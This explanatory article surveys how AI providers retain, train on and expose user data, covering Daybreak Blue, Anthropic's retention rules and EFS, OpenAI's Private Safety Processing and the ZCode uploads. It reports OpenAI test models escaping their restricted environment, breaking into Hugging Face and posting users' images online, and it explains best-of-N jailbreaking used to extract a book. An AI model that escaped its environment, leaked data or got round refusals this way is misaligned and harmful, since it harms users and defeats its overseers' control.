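OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue on August 10, according to Infobae. It gives vetted specialists access to models that refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. OpenAI says individuals who want access have to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with passkeys and hardware keys. OpenAI had promised not to train on conversations while this protection was on, so every individual who met the requirements was automatically opted out of training.

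OpenAI then emailed members that from November 29 it would use their Daybreak Blue sessions to improve its models, "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, quotes the email and reports that the change applied only to personal accounts, not to Business or Enterprise customers. It also didn't cover what members did in ChatGPT outside Daybreak or affect zero data retention arrangements.

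The same email gave individuals another reason to switch to business accounts. From November 20, they would no longer be able to use Daybreak Blue through the API, Infobae reports. Their keys would still work, but the models would return to their usual refusals. Individuals could keep using Daybreak Blue in Codex by signing in with ChatGPT, but the new training rule would apply there.

Security researchers objected at once because their sessions can contain a client's code and unpatched flaws, often in the client's product. The contractor faced the same problem, but more is at stake here because an attacker who learns of an unpatched flaw can use it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that some members also feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their businesses.

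OpenAI partly gave way, sending a second email that promised a separate opt-out for Daybreak sessions on personal accounts, with details to follow shortly before November 29. Cornelißen, relying on another outlet's report of that email, adds that OpenAI may still use interactions that a safety check flags. On November 5, Johnson reported that Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, had said members could continue to opt out and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse of its models, not to train on defenders' work.

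That is narrower than what OpenAI had written. The first email listed stronger safeguards against misuse as only one of the purposes "included" in improving its models. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood on November 4, also allowed the company to use Daybreak sessions to improve its models even with the general setting off, and it mentioned no separate opt-out. Matin may well have described what OpenAI intended, but a researcher with a confidentiality agreement would want to see it in the terms.

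It can also be hard to tell which sessions count. A member of OpenAI's forum asked how to know when Codex was in a Daybreak session. Recent versions of the Codex app have a Daybreak switch, which is off by default, but some older models work without the switch.

It is unclear what took effect on November 29. The next day, OpenAI's page about Daybreak described the programme's models, eligibility rules and settings at length, but mentioned neither training nor an opt-out. According to the page, Daybreak doesn't come with zero data retention by default. Infobae reported that OpenAI had also not said how long it would keep the sessions, whether people would read them, or whether it would filter out unpatched flaws.

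Cornelißen advises members with personal accounts to look for the promised opt-out and, until they find it, to keep clients' undisclosed flaws, passwords and internal system details out of Daybreak. Teams that use it for work can move to a business account, which the change doesn't cover.

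## Storage without training: Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

Providers don't train on inputs from business accounts by default, but they usually still store them for a while. For some companies, the stored copy is the bigger worry. Suppose Alice now works for a firm that makes hospital software, and somebody has copied a patient's record into the test data. If her agent sends a failing test containing that record to a model and the provider keeps it for a month, the firm may break a contract or a privacy law, even if nobody trains on it.

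Such a firm would normally ask for zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its two strongest models. Many customers objected, and in November Anthropic released a substitute.

### How zero data retention worked until June

OpenAI can keep its abuse-monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can have their prompts and responses left out of the logs if OpenAI approves.

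Approved customers can choose between two settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes content only from the abuse logs. ZDR also turns off much of the API's convenience storage, even if the developer's code enables it. This storage is separate from the abuse logs. OpenAI's Responses API, for example, saves responses for at least 30 days by default.

Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) covered ordinary API requests and Claude Code used with a company's API key, according to its *API and data retention* as of June 7, 2026. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan could also qualify. Anthropic turns ZDR on for one organisation account at a time, so a firm that opens another account for a new team has to ask again.

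Apart from what the law obliges it to keep, Anthropic could still store quite a lot under ZDR:

- Features that need storage to work. Batch processing keeps data for 29 days, uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them, and the containers in which Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers can hold data for up to 30 days.
- Other products on the same bill, such as the web console and the Team and Enterprise chat apps.
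- Flagged conversations, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years.
- The results of its safety classifiers, which Anthropic keeps in order to enforce its usage policy.

The API doesn't stop a ZDR customer from using a feature that stores data. If Alice's program uploads `auth.ts` as a file instead of putting its text in the prompt, Anthropic accepts the upload and keeps it. The company calls this "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement", although the developer may not realize they are making that choice. But for customers with HIPAA readiness, Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data, the API blocks most features that the arrangement doesn't cover and returns an error.

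### The rule of June 9

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* introduced mandatory 30-day storage of both models' prompts and outputs on every platform that offers them. Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their data. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

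The rule applies to Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on August 31, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Other Claude models keep their old terms, and Anthropic said it wouldn't impose the rule on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. So a firm could keep ZDR by using a weaker model.

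Anthropic said it needs the stored data because some misuse shows only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect that the same person is trying repeatedly. Stolen API keys are a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary until someone compares them with the owner's normal use.

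This is a good argument for keeping some history. But Anthropic hasn't argued that detection needs 30 days specifically, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. It also doesn't follow that Anthropic has to hold the history itself, and the company later relented on this.

Anthropic said from the start that it wouldn't train on the stored data. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeated this and added that the company had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would.

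Anthropic employees can open a stored conversation only if the company's systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying and downloading, and a log they can't alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic automatically deletes the data unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

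Eligible customers can see part of that log. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that adds an entry each time an employee views a customer's content. Each entry gives the time, the employee's team and a reason, but not the employee's name, and can take two business days to appear. In a beta version, Anthropic also commits the entries to a signed log that customers can check for later changes. This makes entries hard to rewrite, but customers still depend on Anthropic's tools to create them. The feed doesn't cover automated scanning, Enterprise chat seats or Amazon Bedrock.

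Customers can also encrypt the stored data with their own key. But if Anthropic preserves a conversation for an investigation, it re-encrypts that conversation without the customer's key, so the customer can't cut off access by withdrawing the key. An entry in the feed records this.

A company with ZDR can't enter the new arrangement by accident. If Alice's firm has ZDR and she selects Fable 5, the API rejects the request. An administrator must first turn on retention for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the company's API account, and accept additional terms. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, the change applies only to later requests, and the firm's other workspaces keep ZDR. The hospital firm could therefore use Fable 5 for code that contains no patient data and a different model for the rest, as long as its developers keep the two kinds of code apart.

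### Why regulated companies objected

In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

Many regulated customers accepted the safety argument but still couldn't use the models, because rules on storing and reading data apply even if the provider promises not to train on it. A bank that lets another company store its clients' data may have to notify those clients, change contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and financial information that isn't public yet. A customer may be unable to let an Anthropic reviewer read such material, however careful and well supervised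 the reviewer is.

The change was greater on Amazon Bedrock, because many companies had chosen Bedrock so that the model's maker wouldn't see their data. Inference data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside Amazon's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. For Fable 5, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

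AWS's *Data retention* explains the setting behind this. In June, a customer could set an account or project to one of three main modes:

- `none`, in which AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's maker
- `default`, in which AWS may store data if the model's terms call for it, but doesn't share it
- `provider_data_share`, in which AWS may also pass data to the model's maker

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only in `provider_data_share` mode. In any other mode, Bedrock showed them as unavailable and blocked requests. The mode only permits sharing, and each model's terms determine whether it happens, so requests to Claude Opus 4.8 from the same project still didn't reach Anthropic.

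In June, Anthropic's own help page contradicted AWS, stating that Bedrock customers' retained data would stay in their AWS environment. AWS's account is more believable for that period because it matches the setting that customers had to change. A compliance officer who had read only Anthropic's page would have approved the arrangement with the wrong idea of where the data would be kept.

InfoQ collected complaints about the change. A German user called it a deal breaker, and another user asked whether a company with health data would now need a separate agreement with Anthropic, since its existing one was with AWS. The cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock without its neutrality was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. He also worried that American authorities could demand European companies' data from Anthropic. AWS is also an American company, though,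 so Bedrock customers presumably already faced some of that risk.

Farris's more practical complaint was that the sharing mode became available at the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. AWS offered a way to forbid the mode across an organisation, but mentioned it only in a subsection of its documentation. The changes also appeared in the activity log under a different service name from Bedrock's usual one, so existing alarms could miss them.

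Few companies probably shared much data this way at first, because AWS withdrew both models on June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic had requested the withdrawal because of a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock, and by November AWS had changed the terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself now stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may review traffic that a classifier flags. AWS does not share the traffic with Anthropic, which restores the boundary Bedrock customers had wanted, but they still do not get ZDR.

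### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which the history needed to detect misuse can be stored in the customer's cloud account instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including eight members of an industry group that includes the largest American banks.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this offer, which runs until December 31, 2026 on Bedrock. The strict version of the June rule therefore lasted less than three months for these customers.

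Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta on November 23. It stores encrypted records of a customer's traffic in the customer's own storage at Amazon or Google. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules, and must keep the records for 30 days. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays for the storage.

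Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the records. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by breaking into an internal database. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment.

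If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't contain the prompts or responses. The team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversation.

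The investigation may take more work than this suggests. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Presumably the team has to use the identification numbers to find the conversation in the company's other logs, which would be a problem for a company that keeps none. Someone also has to be on duty to handle alerts, including false ones.

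EFS is often described as zero data retention (ZDR), which is true of Anthropic, but a copy of Alice's prompt still exists for 30 days, and her employer has to protect it. Under the older arrangement, there was normally no stored copy anywhere except on her own laptop. Whether this difference matters depends on why the company wanted ZDR. EFS mostly meets the needs of a hospital supplier that mustn't hand patient data to another vendor, but not those of a company that wanted no copy to exist, so that nobody could steal it or demand it in court.

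There is also a safety gap when a company is itself doing something harmful, because it reviews its own case. A bank, by contrast, has every reason to investigate an alert if an outsider steals its API key. The risk is probably small, since Anthropic still gets its own alert, checks each request in real time, and decides who is eligible for EFS. Under the June rule, though, Anthropic's reviewers could have investigated such a case.

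EFS doesn't extend ZDR to features that need storage. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers ordinary API requests, while uploaded files, batch jobs and Anthropic's hosted agents keep their separate storage rules.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI took the opposite public position on August 19, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that OpenAI would keep offering ZDR and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checks on single interactions can miss serious misuse, and its solution was much like EFS.

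For ZDR customers, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong may have to show OpenAI the conversation it wanted to keep private, although sharing it is voluntary. The exception for possible child sexual abuse images still applies, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

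The system is for eligible business and API customers. ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro users never had zero data retention and don't get it now, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI's August promise sounds firmer than the terms that followed. By November, OpenAI had reserved the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after notifying them in writing. It could then keep their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can instead keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. The two companies therefore differ mostly in their defaults: Anthropic withdrew ZDR from every customer of certain models and then made exceptions, while OpenAI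 keeps ZDR but can withdraw it for specific customers.

| Arrangement, as of November 2026 | Who stores the content | Who at the provider can read flagged content | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, used directly | Anthropic | A small group of reviewers | That reviewers open only what the rules allow, and that deletion happens on time |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, without EFS | AWS | AWS staff | The same, but with AWS |
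| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | Nobody | That the provider deletes its temporary copies, and that the scanning software passes on only metadata |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Nobody, except for possible child abuse images | That only the category and severity leave the system, and that OpenAI doesn't withdraw ZDR |

Holding the encryption keys doesn't remove the need for this trust, because the provider's servers still have to read `auth.ts` and the scanning software has to decrypt the records to search them. As of November, OpenAI was in early testing of a method it calls private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them. If it works at scale, customers would no longer have to take OpenAI's word for what happens to a prompt during processing.

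### When a court orders a provider to keep data

All of these arrangements make an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception became very large for OpenAI's users.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The Times and other publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might erase the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

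OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. While the order was in force, it had to keep deleted chats from Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as data from API customers without ZDR. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with ZDR were exempt. OpenAI therefore kept the deleted chats of a small company on the Team plan (now called ChatGPT Business), even though it did not train on them by default.

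OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats after September 26, 2025, and Wang formally lifted the order on October 9, after the two sides reached an agreement. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved and keep preserving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged.

A court can give the same kind of order to a company that stores its own records. If somebody sues Alice's employer while it uses EFS, the last 30 days of its prompts are in its own cloud account, and the other side can ask the court to make the employer keep them.

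## What users could learn about their own data: two OpenAI cases of September 2026

Users can read in a provider's terms what it may do with their inputs, but finding out what it did with a particular file is much harder. In September 2026, two mathematicians wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on their unpublished drafts, and got only a partial answer. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked images from ChatGPT users, but it couldn't warn those users because it could no longer identify them.

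### The Navier-Stokes drafts

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, asks whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit, making the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent about a year on this and related questions as a private project. They used Claude and Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

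Their breakthrough came on August 15, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. They proved that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A week later they confirmed the proof with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

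OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set the model to work on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier-Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster had written to OpenAI on September 3 because of the rumours, and spoke with its staff on September 6. OpenAI published its proof on September 8, shortly after the pair had rushed out their own results.

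In those conversations, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI's staff told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

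The later statement is stronger but narrower. It goes back only to about July 9, so it covers the August breakthrough, presumably the most valuable part of the drafts, but not the earlier months of the project. It also doesn't mention Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products. Perhaps OpenAI could be so definite because it had collected the model's training data before July, but it gives no reason in the quoted statement.

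Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI trained on the drafts. Buckmaster himself said that he didn't know and wasn't accusing anyone.

He had reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI's proof, like the pair's, involves an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else who was taking this route to the Millennium problem. He thought a model given only the problem statement was unlikely to choose it within a few days. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

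Even a similar method wouldn't settle the matter, because it could have other explanations. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI says it assigned them to separate groups of agents, so some agents would have tried the versions with an outside force anyway. Buckmaster also credits the basic approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour may have mattered more than any draft. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might be enough to make a company spend millions to find it first.

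### Reading, retrieving and training

The public argument mixed up three claims: that somebody at OpenAI read the drafts, that an agent retrieved them while working on the problem, and that OpenAI trained a model on them. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that Buckmaster said OpenAI had "scraped" his Codex session, but he claimed much less than that. In Smithsonian Magazine, Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, said that AI companies read people's chats and copy their ideas every day, but the magazine quotes no evidence from him.

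Access logs could show whether somebody read the drafts. They would have to list everyone who opened either man's conversations, especially in the first days of September, and someone outside OpenAI would have to check that the list was complete. Anthropic's Access Transparency feed gives some of its business customers a record of this kind, but Buckmaster had to rely on what OpenAI told him.

To find out whether an agent retrieved the drafts, an investigator would need the record of what the agents did. OpenAI says the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier-Stokes. That is too many for people to read, but a program could search for passages from the drafts in those messages and in the files the agents opened. A description of the agents' permissions would be weaker evidence, because other OpenAI research agents had escaped their restrictions earlier that summer.

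The claim that OpenAI trained on the drafts is the hardest to settle. OpenAI would have to check whether the two men's accounts allowed training, and then whether any of the drafts had entered the training data. It detaches training data from accounts, so it can't search by Buckmaster's name. But he still has the drafts, and OpenAI could presumably search the data for matching text.

Even if the search found a match, the model might have solved the problem without it. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the drafts and run both versions on the problem many times, since a single success or failure could be luck. Willison calculates that the output from the September effort alone would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time. Retraining would add to that cost.

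Any company that trains on user data would have to say "cannot rule out" to a user whose account allowed training, so the phrase isn't a confession. But it leaves open whether Buckmaster's account was eligible and whether his drafts were in the data, which OpenAI could investigate with reasonable effort.

### The leaked images

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe incident of its kind that OpenAI has found. OpenAI then searched its logs for other things its agents had done.

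On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had found 53 instances in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting websites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were unlisted, so the images didn't appear in search engines, but anyone who had the address could open them. The hosts had removed most of the images by then, and OpenAI was still trying to have the rest removed.

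Many reports mention 53 images, but Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) points out that OpenAI hadn't said whether one instance could involve several images. OpenAI also declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*.

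The agents were part of OpenAI's research environment, not the assistants users had been talking to. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that they sent out training and evaluation data while using outside services. Most of that data was unrelated to users. Clubic's *OpenAI : des images privées d’utilisateurs envoyées par erreur* reports that the agents posted the images before OpenAI tightened the controls on its research environment in August. Altman admitted that the company had investigated and disclosed such incidents more slowly than he wanted.

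The images came from accounts that allowed training. Lidovky.cz reports that these users agreed to it, but Mills says more precisely that they hadn't opted out. Personal ChatGPT accounts allow training by default, so some of these users may never have seen the setting.

Before a company can train a model on user data, it has to store the data as ordinary files, which programs then open. OpenAI's agents leaked the images themselves, not a model's reproductions of them. A user who allows training therefore takes on two risks. A model may later reproduce what it learned, and the stored copy may leak before or after any model has learned from it, which promises about model outputs don't prevent.

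Business accounts avoided this leak because OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless an administrator opts in. Businesses can still leak data through their own agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI agents, told Mills that an agent with access to a company's sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an employee's instruction.

### What de-identification removes

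De-identification means removing the details that connect data to a person. Before training, OpenAI removes metadata, names and contact information, according to The Straits Times. Clubic reports that it also separates the content from the account and masks some personal data with a filter. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices warned that the process might miss some personal information, which could then leak while a model was working with it.

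De-identification probably gave users some protection in the image leak, since a stranger who found a link shouldn't have seen a user's name attached to it. But it also kept the users from learning about the leak. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it couldn't notify them because its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with their owners.

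If OpenAI had kept a record of who supplied each image, it could have warned the people affected, but anyone who stole that record along with the images could have matched every image to a name.

European law normally gives people a right to find out what personal data a company holds about them. But Article 11 of the GDPR largely excuses a company from answering if it can show that it is unable to identify them, unless they supply information that makes it possible. A ChatGPT user could perhaps send OpenAI a copy of an image for comparison, but someone who has uploaded hundreds would hardly know which one to send, or have any reason to ask.

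As with source code, a filter for personal details leaves most of what matters in a mathematical draft:

| Material | What the filter would typically remove | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| A photo | The account name, and the place and time stored in the file | The picture, including faces and any readable text |
| `auth.ts` and its tests | Email addresses in comments, names and phone numbers in test data | The login code with any flaws, the structure of the program, most internal names |
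| A draft proof | The authors' names and universities | The whole argument |

Names are the least valuable part of a draft proof to a competitor. If Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might learn his method, removing his name from the training data would do little to reassure him. De-identification might even make things worse for him, because it removes the evidence of whose idea it was.

The content can also identify its authors. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else taking his route to the Navier-Stokes problem, so a specialist who read an anonymous draft might well guess who wrote it. Someone could likewise identify Alice if `auth.ts` contains the name of an internal server or an unreleased product.

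### How much training data models reproduce

Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what it means to use somebody's data to improve a model. He asks whether a stranger who requests an API key might receive one that Codex had read in Willison's files, and whether a competitor could learn about plans he had discussed with ChatGPT. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, he added the example of a partial proof that helps a later model solve the problem for someone else.

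A leaked API key is useful only if the model reproduces it exactly, but plans and proofs could influence a model's answers even if it never repeated a sentence from them. An OpenAI employee once assured Willison that the company works hard to prevent exact reproduction, which it calls regurgitation, but wouldn't tell him how.

Researchers often test for exact reproduction with published books, because they can compare the output with the original. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more, and then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

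Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without the researchers having to get around any safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they had to use best-of-N jailbreaking. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

These percentages don't apply to Alice's code. Models memorise text much more readily when it occurs often in their training data, and the web has many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, while `auth.ts` might occur only once. The researchers also started from the book's opening words, and a stranger normally wouldn't have the opening of a private file. Still, the experiment shows that a model's weights can hold a long text almost word for word, and that a company's safeguards don't always stop the model from reproducing it.

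Somebody in Buckmaster's position, by contrast, has the text and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Researchers call a test for this a membership inference attack. It relies on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest membership inference attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters, including reference models for comparison, on web text, so they knew exactly which texts each model was trained on. The attack did better than chance, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick the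 training text less than seven times in ten.

Today's leading models are far larger, so the figure may not apply to them. But the test is harder for an outsider to run on OpenAI's internal model, because an outsider can't train reference versions of it. Buckmaster would have had little chance of settling the question by himself, even with full access to the finished model.

### Why deleting a chat doesn't undo training

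If Alice deletes a ChatGPT conversation from an account that allows training, a copy of the text may already be in a training dataset. OpenAI says it can't trace the leaked images back to an account to warn the owner, so it presumably can't trace them to carry out a deletion either.

Once OpenAI has trained a model on the text, the text has also affected the model's weights. In each step of training, software gives the model a batch of examples, measures how far off its predictions are, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so after many thousands of steps, the effect of one draft is mixed up with the effects of everything that came later, and engineers can't simply subtract it.

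The only sure way to remove the draft's influence from a model is to go back to a version that wasn't trained on the draft and repeat the rest of the training without it. For a leading model, this costs far too much to do whenever a user asks. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which usually train the model a little further so that it stops producing certain material. It's hard to check whether such a method has removed the material or only made it harder to extract. With something like a proof strategy, it isn't clear what would have to be removed.

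A provider can also filter the model's output, such as by blocking anything that looks like an API key. This may prevent the harm, but it doesn't change the weights. Replacing the key is safer, because then it no longer matters whether a model can reproduce the old one. Alice can't replace a trade secret or an unpublished idea, so for these she has to check her training setting before she sends the file. If she also keeps a dated record of the setting and her account type, she can at least show later whether the provider was allowed to train on the file.

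## How coding agents have exposed or destroyed private data

The images in September's leak came from OpenAI's own research environment. A coding agent on a developer's machine can do similar harm to files that no provider has collected for training. The tool's maker may have built it to upload more than the user expects, or somebody may plant instructions that the model follows. Malware on the same machine can use an installed agent. An agent can also do serious damage by mistake.

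### ZCode: a tool that packed up whole projects

ZCode is a coding agent from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. In September 2026, the developer ferstar was freeing up disk space when he noticed that ZCode's data folder had grown to more than 700 MB. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) reports that the folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project he was working on, and a record of 564 failed attempts by ZCode to upload it to Alibaba's cloud storage.

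Except for downloaded dependencies and a few other things, ZCode packed the whole project, including files the agent had never opened. In one snapshot of 42,411 files, nearly 90% of the data was in the `.git` folder, where the version-control program git keeps a project's history.

That history can be more sensitive than the current files. Stan (2026) points out in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that the history still contains passwords that were committed and later removed, along with abandoned branches and internal server names. Suppose Alice once committed a database password in `auth.ts` and removed it the next day. An agent that reads `auth.ts` now sends only the current version, but a ZCode snapshot would also have included the one with the password.

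ZCode encrypted the archive so that only Z.ai's servers could decrypt it. ferstar could tell what was inside because ZCode had left a readable list of its files on his disk. He argues that the only purpose of encrypting the archive this way is to let the server read the code at any time. That goes a bit too far, because any feature that processes code in the cloud needs a server that can read it. But the design is evidence against the archives being simply the user's own backups, since the user couldn't have restored them without Z.ai.

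Z.ai apologised on September 18. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company traced the uploads to "codebase indexing", a feature used to restore earlier versions and to run Repo Wiki, which writes reference pages about a project. Z.ai said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was finished, and that the feature had been on by default after its launch. ferstar, however, found that ZCode made and sent snapshots whenever a user was logged in. The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* reports that developers also complained that they had no switch to turn the feature off and that Z.ai's privacy policy hadn't mentioned it.

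It's unclear how much code Z.ai received. The company said the problem affected some users but didn't give a number. ZCode never uploaded ferstar's 313 MB archive, although some summaries of the case say otherwise. It did upload a 15 KB file, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*. A second blogger, Feng Ruohang, reported at least three uploaded files.

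Chengming Technology, a Chinese company, retracted the most serious accusation three days after making it, saying that it had "wrong evidence". It had said on September 18 that ZCode had uploaded six of the company's workspaces, including complete source code, database passwords and employees' personal information.

By then, Z.ai had published ZCode's source code and, in version 3.14.0, removed Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots. It also said it had kept none of the data and never trained on it. *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reprints the company's summary of two outside checks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and found no function in the new version that could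 send out a snapshot.

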